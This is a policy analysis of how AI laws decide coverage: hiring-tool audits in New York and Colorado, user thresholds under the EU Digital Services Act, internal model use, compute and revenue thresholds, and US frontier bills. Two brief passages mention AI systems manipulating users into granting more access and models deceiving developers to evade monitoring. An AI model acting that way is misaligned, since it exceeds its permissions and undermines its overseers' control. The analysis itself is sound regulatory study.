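The duties also differ. New York requires the employer to commission and publish a yearly audit and to notify candidates. Colorado requires the employer to give notice before using the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, to explain in plain language what part the tool played. Rejected applicants can also correct wrong personal data. In Case A, hundreds of people could receive that explanation, and some would learn for the first time that software had ranked them.

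Declared intent still matters in Colorado's law, because a developer has to give deployers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. The provider in Case A excluded hiring, so this provision doesn't require it to give the employer any documentation. The employer may therefore have little to tell applicants about how the assistant works.

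The employer might try to rely on the provider's terms, because Colorado excludes software that converses with consumers if an acceptable use policy prohibits its use in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer that deliberately asks for a ranking intends such a use, so this defence should fail. The law also excludes advertising, so it avoids the false alarm in the Texas bill, which could have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement.

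### The missing audits in New York

New York has the longest record of enforcing a trigger of this kind. *Null Compliance*, which found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers, drew its sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators each searched several employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

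The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. These replies may not be typical, but they show how employers use their freedom to decide whether the law covers them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. The trigger had changed that company's behaviour in a way that no published audit would have revealed.

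The audits that employers did publish probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Published audits report *impact ratios*, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the assistant in Case A picked 30 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men, the rates would be 15% and 25%, and the women's impact ratio would be 15 / 25 = 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

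Only nine of the 386 ratios that *Null Compliance* collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers couldn't establish why. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, which is a small number for a city with so many large employers.

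SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that legislators first planned to cover most automated hiring tools but narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that employers had too much discretion.

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, found that the city's enforcement was also weak. The auditors found potential problems in employers' posted audits that the city had missed. They also tested the city's complaint hotline. According to DLA Piper, it misrouted 75% of their calls about hiring tools, so those calls never reached the responsible department. Staff had also judged possible violations without using their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

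The department is now more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, a former consumer protection director at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The department also has more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics. These resources should help it check audits properly, but they won't help it identify which employers ought to have one.

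A short declaration would help more. The city could require every employer that uses an automated hiring tool to say so and, if it claims the law doesn't apply, to explain why. An employer that used a tool and filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and inspectors could compare the stated reason with what recruiters do. The EU imposes a similar duty on providers that claim an exception from the high-risk class.

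Colorado's law improves on New York's in one way, by requiring deployers to keep compliance records for three years after a decision. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, generally after giving the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for enforcement in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

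### Nominal review and invisible use

An employer has a financial reason to prefer a manager who hurries through the review. Suppose a proper review takes five minutes per application and a manager's time costs 40 euros an hour. Reviewing 400 applications takes about 33 hours and costs 1,333 euros, while approving the whole batch in ten minutes costs about 7 euros. For an employer with 50 such vacancies a year, the difference is more than 66,000 euros. Where careful review exempts a tool from the rules, as in California, an employer can save that money by falsely claiming that someone reviews the applications carefully.

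Records of how often managers change the ranking are useful but ambiguous. A manager who never changes it may be approving everything blindly, or the ranking may be good. An inspector could tell which by planting mistakes in the ranking, such as placing a strong applicant near the bottom. If the manager misses 18 of 20 mistakes, the review is a formality, whatever the company's procedures require. The employer would have to correct the planted mistakes before anyone was turned down because of them.

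Nobody can check a use of AI they don't know about. A recruiter can paste CVs into a personal chatbot account, get a ranking, and type the chosen names into the company's ordinary hiring system. The employer doesn't know, so it posts no notice. The rejected applicants don't know either, so they can't complain or ask for a review. A regulator that relies on complaints would miss this even if it were well funded.

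Employers may also prefer not to know how their recruiters use AI, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the penalty for a missing audit, as *Null Compliance* notes. A law can weaken that incentive by making employers responsible for what recruiters do with AI at work, even without the employer's approval. Providers could detect some hidden use from their own records, but only by reading more of what customers type, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

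### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried a trigger that changes with the number of patients an AI system has treated. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets a system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

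This setting is easy to define and check. Everyone knows that the system is prescribing, for which condition and from which list, so New York's uncertainty about who falls under the rule doesn't arise. The low stakes also make the early steps reasonable, because a poor choice of acne cream can irritate someone's skin, but the patient can usually stop using it.

The patient numbers would be much too small for a riskier drug. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. Any such scheme must also specify whether the count restarts when the developer changes the model, since 500 good decisions by an old version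 are weaker evidence about a new one.

### An agent's permissions

Nolla's system may prescribe only from a list, and that limit is part of its deployment context, just as the clinic and the patient are. Permissions matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its *permissions*, the authorisations to use them. They treat both as separate from deployment context, but a legal trigger can consider all three.

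Suppose the employer in Case A connects the assistant to the company's email account, which is an affordance. The employer might permit the assistant to read messages, draft replies, or send them without approval. With permission to send, the assistant could rank the applicants and reject the bottom 300 before any manager arrived at work. The model, company and vacancy would be the same, but nobody could stop a mistake in time.

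A law could apply whenever an agent is able to reject an applicant or move a large sum of money without human approval. This is easier to check than how much an AI influenced a human decision, such as how much weight a manager gave to its ranking, because software records permissions and a regulator can inspect them before the agent starts work. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An employer that removed an agent's permission to send rejections would avoid the law's requirements by reducing the risk.

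Requiring approval would reduce the risk very little if the hurried manager clicked "approve all" every morning. Permission settings also miss influence that an agent has without acting, such as when it only makes recommendations and people always accept them. A trigger based on permissions can therefore add to a test of influence but can't replace it.

The recorded permissions may also be wrong. An agent that can run programs may reach files nobody meant to open to it. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems could in future manipulate users into granting them more access. Ordinary mistakes can widen an agent's access too, as the setup error in the UK's Zero Energy test did. An inspector should therefore test what an agent can reach, as well as read the list of what its owner has allowed.

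## User numbers, release and internal use

The number of people who use a system and whether its developer has released it are easier for an inspector to check than what an agent can access or how carefully a manager reads a ranking, both of which take time to establish. Regulators can apply a law based on either of the first two facts without knowing what people use the system for.

### Forty-five million users

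The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* explains that lawmakers believed services of this size could create or amplify risks to society. Providers count their own users and publish a six-month average at least twice a year.

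On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a class that had contained only Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

A person counts as a search user after submitting a query and seeing indexed information in reply. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), providers should count each person once, however many devices that person uses. Providers may exclude bots they can identify, but they may not track people merely to avoid counting them twice. OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT's search function, as the company confirmed in a statement reported by PYMNTS.

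| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Because an average lags behind such fast growth, ChatGPT search had probably passed the threshold of 45 million users by March 2025, although its average was still below it. The next figure was far above the threshold, but the Commission was still assessing the service in April 2026, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, 15 months after the end of the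 first period in which its average exceeded the threshold.

### Which part of ChatGPT the Commission designated

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission could have considered the platform category instead, but *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that platforms are protected from liability for content their users upload. That protection fits a chatbot badly because a chatbot writes its own answers.

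Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan, citing Politico, reports that it excludes most conversations. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. Their reading seems better for the risk assessment, because a user can move from a web search to an ordinary chat within one conversation. The decision's scope will remain uncertain until the Commission starts supervising the service.

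Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT works like a search engine even without web access, since it answers questions from patterns it learned from much of the internet. That stretches the definition of a search engine, because a model answering without web access isn't searching any websites.

The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, among others. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* also lists requirements for a yearly independent audit and a compliance function separate from the rest of the business. OpenAI must also publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses this right of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away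 from news sites. Fines for violations can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

### How counting and dividing a service change the result

When the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, it counted only the 51.7 million users of Channels, the feature for broadcasting to large audiences. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) explains that private messaging is outside the DSA's definition of a platform. If Channels had had 40 million users, WhatsApp would have stayed below the threshold however many people sent private messages.

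The fashion retailer Zalando wanted to count only the people who used the part of its site where other sellers offer goods. It put their number at about 30 million, based on the value of those sellers' sales. But it couldn't tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen those sellers' products, so the Commission counted all of them. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025). Zalando has appealed that ruling.

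A company that can separate its users may therefore report a lower number, which gives it a reason to keep good records. The American intended-use test discourages such record-keeping, because knowing what customers do can count against the company.

AI developers can also influence the count by changing how often their software searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries. Suppose a service has 100 million users who each send ten messages a month, and each message has an independent 46% chance of starting a search. About 99.8 million people would see at least one search result and count as users. If the developer cut the search rate to 5%, only about 40 million would count, although people would be asking the same questions. The answers would often be worse, so few developers would do this just to avoid the DSA.

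The Commission still has no binding method for counting users. In cases that Meta and TikTok brought over their supervisory fees, the General Court ruled that the Commission must adopt a single method, and the Commission appealed. In February 2026 it made the task a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026). The method hardly matters for ChatGPT, which has about four times as many search users as the threshold requires, but a count 4% lower would have kept the gaming platform Roblox off the list. The Commission designated Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, with 46.6 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

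The number of users is a sensible trigger for rules on harms that grow with the audience, such as false information before an election. It is a poor trigger in both invented cases. The 400 applicants in Case A face the same risk whether the office assistant has a thousand users or 100 million, and a single criminal could do great damage with the model in Case B.

### What counts as release under the AI Act

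Many of the AI Act's duties begin when a product is placed on the market or put into service. *Placing on the market* means first supplying an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

The term "putting into service" applies to systems but not to models. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the interface and tools that people need to use it. If a developer keeps a new model to itself but its staff use the model at work, the developer has put a system into service but hasn't obviously placed the model on the market.

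Recital 97 in the Act's preamble closes part of this gap. If a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that this would cover most models in internal use, because staff normally use them through a system with tools and access to company data. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A small model can therefore stay outside the rules for models while only its developer uses it.

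The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as any research and testing done before release. Kwon and Casper think a developer can't rely on the scientific exclusion when it uses AI to speed up work on its next commercial model. That seems right, but no court has ruled on it.

### Three gaps in rules on internal use

Developers often restrict internal models less than the versions customers use. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. Internal use is also now substantial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper note.

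Kwon and Casper compare how four laws and proposals dealt with such use as of January 2026.

| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk management throughout a model's life, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Risk review before extensive internal use, and regular summaries to the state | What "extensively" means |
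| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration every two years | What "extensively" means |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Code, training data and model weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the developer's custody |

The gap in scope is that developers may not know, or may choose not to see, when internal use brings them under a law. If 20 engineers try a model for a week and 2,000 employees later rely on it every day, the later use is surely extensive, but SB 53 doesn't specify where between the two its duty begins.

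Internal models change constantly, so an assessment can be out of date before the next one is done. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it further on company code and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change may look minor, and the developer usually decides whether together they are large enough to report. The EU code names events that should prompt an update, including access to more tools, but it also leaves the decision to the provider.

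Regulators also lack information about internal models. Users, journalists and competitors may notice problems with a released product, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model. Even a regulator that can demand documents may therefore not know which company to ask. New York's register lists the developers but not the models they run internally.

California addresses this gap most directly by requiring reports. Large frontier developers, which the law defines by training compute and revenue, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. California also protects employees who report certain dangers. But the state does not receive the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way to check the summaries.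 The summaries could still warn officials months before release if the developer is honest. If the developer leaves out the worst results, an employee might be the only person able to expose the omission.

### Computation after release

Duties that begin at release usually cover the model as it was on that day, not abilities that users gain later by paying for more *inference*, the computation that runs a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use far more inference.

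The amount of compute used for inference also determines how much work a model does. Running a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, at two operations per parameter. If a developer runs 10,000 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, they use 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days, which equals the EU's threshold for training compute. The total shows that the developer relies heavily on the model, but not what the copies are doing, which could be translating manuals or searching for software flaws.

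The EU code lists an increase in inference compute among the reasons to update a model report. Ansari assesses 20 ways to govern inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. They draw on proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records, methods for checking which model a provider is running, and controls on what agents can do. Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that large providers already sell or use.

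Governments may not be able to enforce them right away. The ratings assume a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill, and Ansari judges none of the mechanisms adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A cloud company also can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run does.

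### Case B before and after launch

Suppose the developer in Case B trains its hacking model with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Before launch, its engineers use the model only to look for weaknesses in the company's own network. That is probably a purely internal process under Recital 97, so the AI Act's duties for models don't yet apply. Yet someone could steal the model, or an employee could use it to attack another company. If training had crossed the threshold, the developer would already have had to notify the Commission.

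Launch gives many more people access to the model and lets outsiders test it for the first time. The developer must then provide the documentation required for any general-purpose model, but placing the model on the market doesn't by itself oblige anyone to test its hacking ability. That obligation applies only if the model meets a capability criterion or the Commission designates it. If the developer releases the model for download, any testing should happen before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

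### Earlier coverage and the burden on research

Applying full duties from the start of development would cover the stolen model but also every failed experiment, so the early duty should be light. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer trains 200 experimental models a year and a full assessment costs 300,000 euros. Assessing all of them would cost 60 million euros. Filing a 3,000-euro notice for each model, and fully assessing only the ten that staff come to rely on, would cost 3.6 million.

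Lawmakers would still have to define reliance. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether a model does consequential work for the company, can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow the risk more closely than a release date does, but regulators would mostly depend on the developer to report them. Reduced safeguards alone would also be a bad trigger, because safety researchers build models that behave badly to study them, and a full assessment of each one could slow that work.

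The other option they discuss is a limit on total inference compute, which developers would find harder to game. It could make "extensively" measurable in California and New York, since a model that uses large amounts of compute every working day is no longer just an experiment. But a long series of safety tests could also cross the limit, and a dangerous model could stay far below it, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap attacks on the UK's simulated network suggest.

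## Rules that combine triggers

None of the triggers discussed so far reliably covers both the employer in Case A and the developer in Case B. Many recent laws and bills therefore combine several triggers. Some apply if a system meets any one of them, and others only if it meets them all. This choice largely determines which systems a law wrongly covers or misses.

### Either trigger or both

Suppose a compute trigger misses 30% of risky systems, a capability test misses 20%, and their misses are independent. If a law applies when a system meets either trigger, a risky system escapes only if both miss it, which happens in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of cases. If the law requires both, it catches 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of risky systems and misses 44%.

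But a law that accepts either trigger produces more false alarms than one that requires both. If the compute trigger catches 10% of harmless systems and the test catches 5%, accepting either catches 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% of them, while requiring both catches 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

| Rule | Risky systems missed | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 30% | 10% |
| Capability test alone | 20% | 5% |
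| Either trigger | 6% | 14.5% |
| Both triggers | 44% | 0.5% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are risky. A rule that applies when a system meets either trigger catches 38 more risky systems than a rule that requires both, but also raises 126 more false alarms. If compliance costs 300,000 euros per system, those false alarms cost 37.8 million euros. Assuming that the duties prevent the harm, the broader rule is worth its cost if a missed system causes more than about 1 million euros of damage on average. For a reporting form that costs 3,000 euros, the break-even figure is about 10,000 euros. It therefore makes sense to impose light duties when a system meets either trigger, and to require both for heavy duties unless missing a risky system would be disastrous.

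Combining triggers also changes the cost of evading a rule. A firm must avoid both triggers if either one is enough for the rule to apply, but only the cheaper one if the rule requires both. In Case A, rewriting the terms of service cost 5,000 euros before any penalty, a redesign cost 400,000 and compliance cost 300,000. If either trigger is enough, avoiding both would cost 405,000 euros, which is more than compliance, so the provider complies. If the law requires both, the provider escapes it by spending 5,000 euros on new terms, however good the capability test is.

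### When one company supplies both facts

These figures change if the mistakes are not independent. Among 100 risky systems, the compute trigger misses 30, and an independent test would miss 6 of those 30. But suppose the developer counts the compute and runs the test. If it leaves part of a training run out of its count, it has the same reason to test with weak prompts. If the test misses 15 of the 30, a law that accepts either trigger misses 15% of risky systems instead of 6%. In the worst case, all 20 systems that the test misses are among the 30, and adding the compute trigger to the test catches no additional systems.

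If the two triggers tend to miss the same risky systems, a law that requires both would miss 30 + 20 − 15 = 35% of risky systems instead of 44%, which is still more than either trigger misses alone.

Two triggers can also miss the same model when the company is honest. A small, specialised hacking model, for example, could escape both a compute threshold and a test of general ability. Dishonesty is easier to catch when the evidence comes from different sources, such as a cloud company that confirms the compute and a public institute that runs the tests. But the test must also cover a danger that the compute figure can't reveal.

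### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans certain systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Intimate material here means realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council explain that providers may not put a system on the market or into service if either of these conditions holds:

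- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

An app sold for "undressing" people in photographs meets the intent condition. An image editor sold to fashion retailers might be advertised only for catalogues, but some users ask it to remove clothes from pictures of their classmates. The ban applies to this editor too if the request works repeatedly and the provider has no effective filter. A single result would not be enough, because the result has to be reproducible.

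Under the high-risk rules, a provider can exclude hiring from its system's intended purpose by consistently ruling it out in writing, but such an exclusion is much less likely to work here. The recital lists usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, along with filtered training data, trained refusals and checks on outputs. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or that others report.

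For deployers, the ban depends only on purpose. A retailer can lawfully use an image editor with weak safeguards for its catalogue, and does not break the ban if the editor produces a prohibited image by accident. Someone who gets around a good filter to make such an image does break it. This division makes sense because providers control the safeguards and users know what they are trying to make.

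The ban doesn't stop providers from developing the underlying ability to generate images. The easiest lawful way to avoid the ban is to build safeguards that work, so a company that changes its product for this reason usually makes it less harmful. Few of the other triggers have this advantage.

Downloadable models will be the difficult cases. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around a safeguard that need no "significant technical modification", but a user with modest skills may be able to retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. Authorities will have to decide whether such retraining counts as a significant modification. The recital lets them consider how a provider released its system when judging what corrections it must make. This is fair to a developer that cannot recall its model, but it gives victims less protection.

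In Case A, lawmakers could use the same trigger to impose high-risk duties instead of a ban. Ranking applicants is a foreseeable and reproducible result of giving an office assistant 400 applications, so the provider would have to meet those duties or build a safeguard. The safeguard would be hard to build because an employer could remove the word "applicant" and ask the assistant to rank 400 anonymous biographies, a request that looks much like one from a teacher or a prize committee.

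### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has two levels of coverage. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

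The heaviest duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and provide the state with summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The amended Act instead adopts California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

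The change matters for a laboratory with rich investors and few customers. If it spends $2 billion on training and earns $10 million, it meets the original New York spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. Its model may be as dangerous as a competitor's, and its security may be worse. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but it poorly reflects what the company's model can do.

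California and New York also set a higher compute threshold than the EU. A model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, is above the EU threshold but below the threshold in both states, however much its developer earns.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the company, and they suggested a trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The law would cover how the company manages risk across all its work, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

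This avoids several problems with counting compute model by model. A covered company can't escape by splitting a training run or distilling a large model into a small one, because its total spending barely changes. It also has less reason to avoid tests, since a bad result doesn't bring it under the law. And the duties can begin before a model is finished, which helps the rules cover internal use.

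The main objection to company-based rules is that a company spending far less than $1 billion can build a dangerous model, such as a small one that specialises in hacking. Defenders can answer that new dangers usually appear first at the biggest spenders, which gives society time to prepare before smaller companies catch up. In hacking, smaller companies may catch up within months.

Companies could also move work to a partner they don't formally control, or classify AI spending as something else. Adding up affiliates' spending covers simple subsidiaries, but a joint venture between independent firms is harder to cover. A company-based rule can also burden harmless work at a large company, though the burden is smaller if the company writes one risk plan and applies the strict parts only to its most capable models.

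The proposal was never meant to deal with Case A. The employer probably spends nothing on AI research, and even if the provider is large enough to be covered, a plan for preventing disasters won't help a rejected applicant.

### The FRONTIER Act's coverage test

A federal bill introduced in July 2026 combines California's compute threshold with a version of the spending test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

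| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Basic tier |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation |

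Each higher tier also carries the duties of those below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Capability starts to matter once a developer reaches the large tier. The developer's framework must then set risk thresholds and explain how it checks whether each model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The developer therefore chooses the capability thresholds, subject to federal minimum requirements and an outside audit.

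Four invented developers, each with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, show how the state and federal tests differ.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Heaviest duties in California and New York | FRONTIER tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research startup | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | No | Frontier developer |
| Growing laboratory | $300 million | $600 million | $3 billion | No | Large |
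| Industrial conglomerate | $20 billion | $60 billion | $600 million | Yes | Frontier developer |
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion | Yes | Very large |

The spending test handles the conglomerate and the growing laboratory better, because it is based on their spending on AI instead of their sales. But the startup still falls outside the large tier, even though it has spent twice the required amount, because the bill also requires revenue above $50 million. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap and add little burden, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

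Because the definition of spending includes money spent on security and evaluation, a developer just above $1 billion could drop out of the large tier by cutting its safety work. Excluding those costs would remove this incentive, but some companies might then relabel ordinary research as evaluation.

Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires this official to consider advances in algorithms when setting the thresholds, yet such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a broader power that would let policymakers replace the measure itself if it stopped working.

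The bill also requires a response to "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that these incidents count even if nobody has been harmed. An event trigger doesn't depend on a forecast of what a model can do, but the bill applies this one only to models that have already crossed the compute threshold.

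### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the state of play

Two further proposals would intervene more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. A licence makes it hard for a company to release a model first and argue about risk later, but a duty tied only to release doesn't cover internal use.

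The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment would help address the EU Act's internal-use gap. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight. A limit on growth needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, the issue in the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity.

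| Proposal | Key coverage or timing test | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | In the July text, 10^26 operations, then revenue and AI spending | Independent verification organisations | July bill referred to House committees; revised bill since published |
| MONITOR | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
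| SAFE AI | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the target only as frontier AI and gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold. The boundary matters a great deal for a bill this strict, because placing evaluators in 50 companies is a much bigger job than placing them in 5.

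None of the proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so SAFE AI is the only one of the three current proposals with sponsors from both parties. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of MONITOR on 3 December. Bills that this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

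Hashim and colleagues note that none of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so state coverage tests would still matter if Congress passed one of these bills. The invented conglomerate could be in FRONTIER's lowest tier and still be subject to California's heaviest duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

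Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A compute or spending threshold chosen today could be badly out of date by then.

### Cheap filters followed by tests

Regulators can also apply triggers in sequence. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to decide which models to test, then using the test results to decide which developers have heavy duties.

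Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the compute filter and capability test have the error rates given earlier, with independent errors. The filter selects 14 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. The test then identifies about 11 of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags about 5 of the harmless ones. At 200,000 euros per test, testing these 112 models costs 22.4 million euros, compared with 200 million for all 1,000.

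Testing fewer models means missing more dangerous ones. Testing every model would have found 16, about 5 more than the sequence finds. The sequence misses 44% of dangerous models, the same share as a rule that requires both triggers, because heavy duties apply only to models flagged at both steps.

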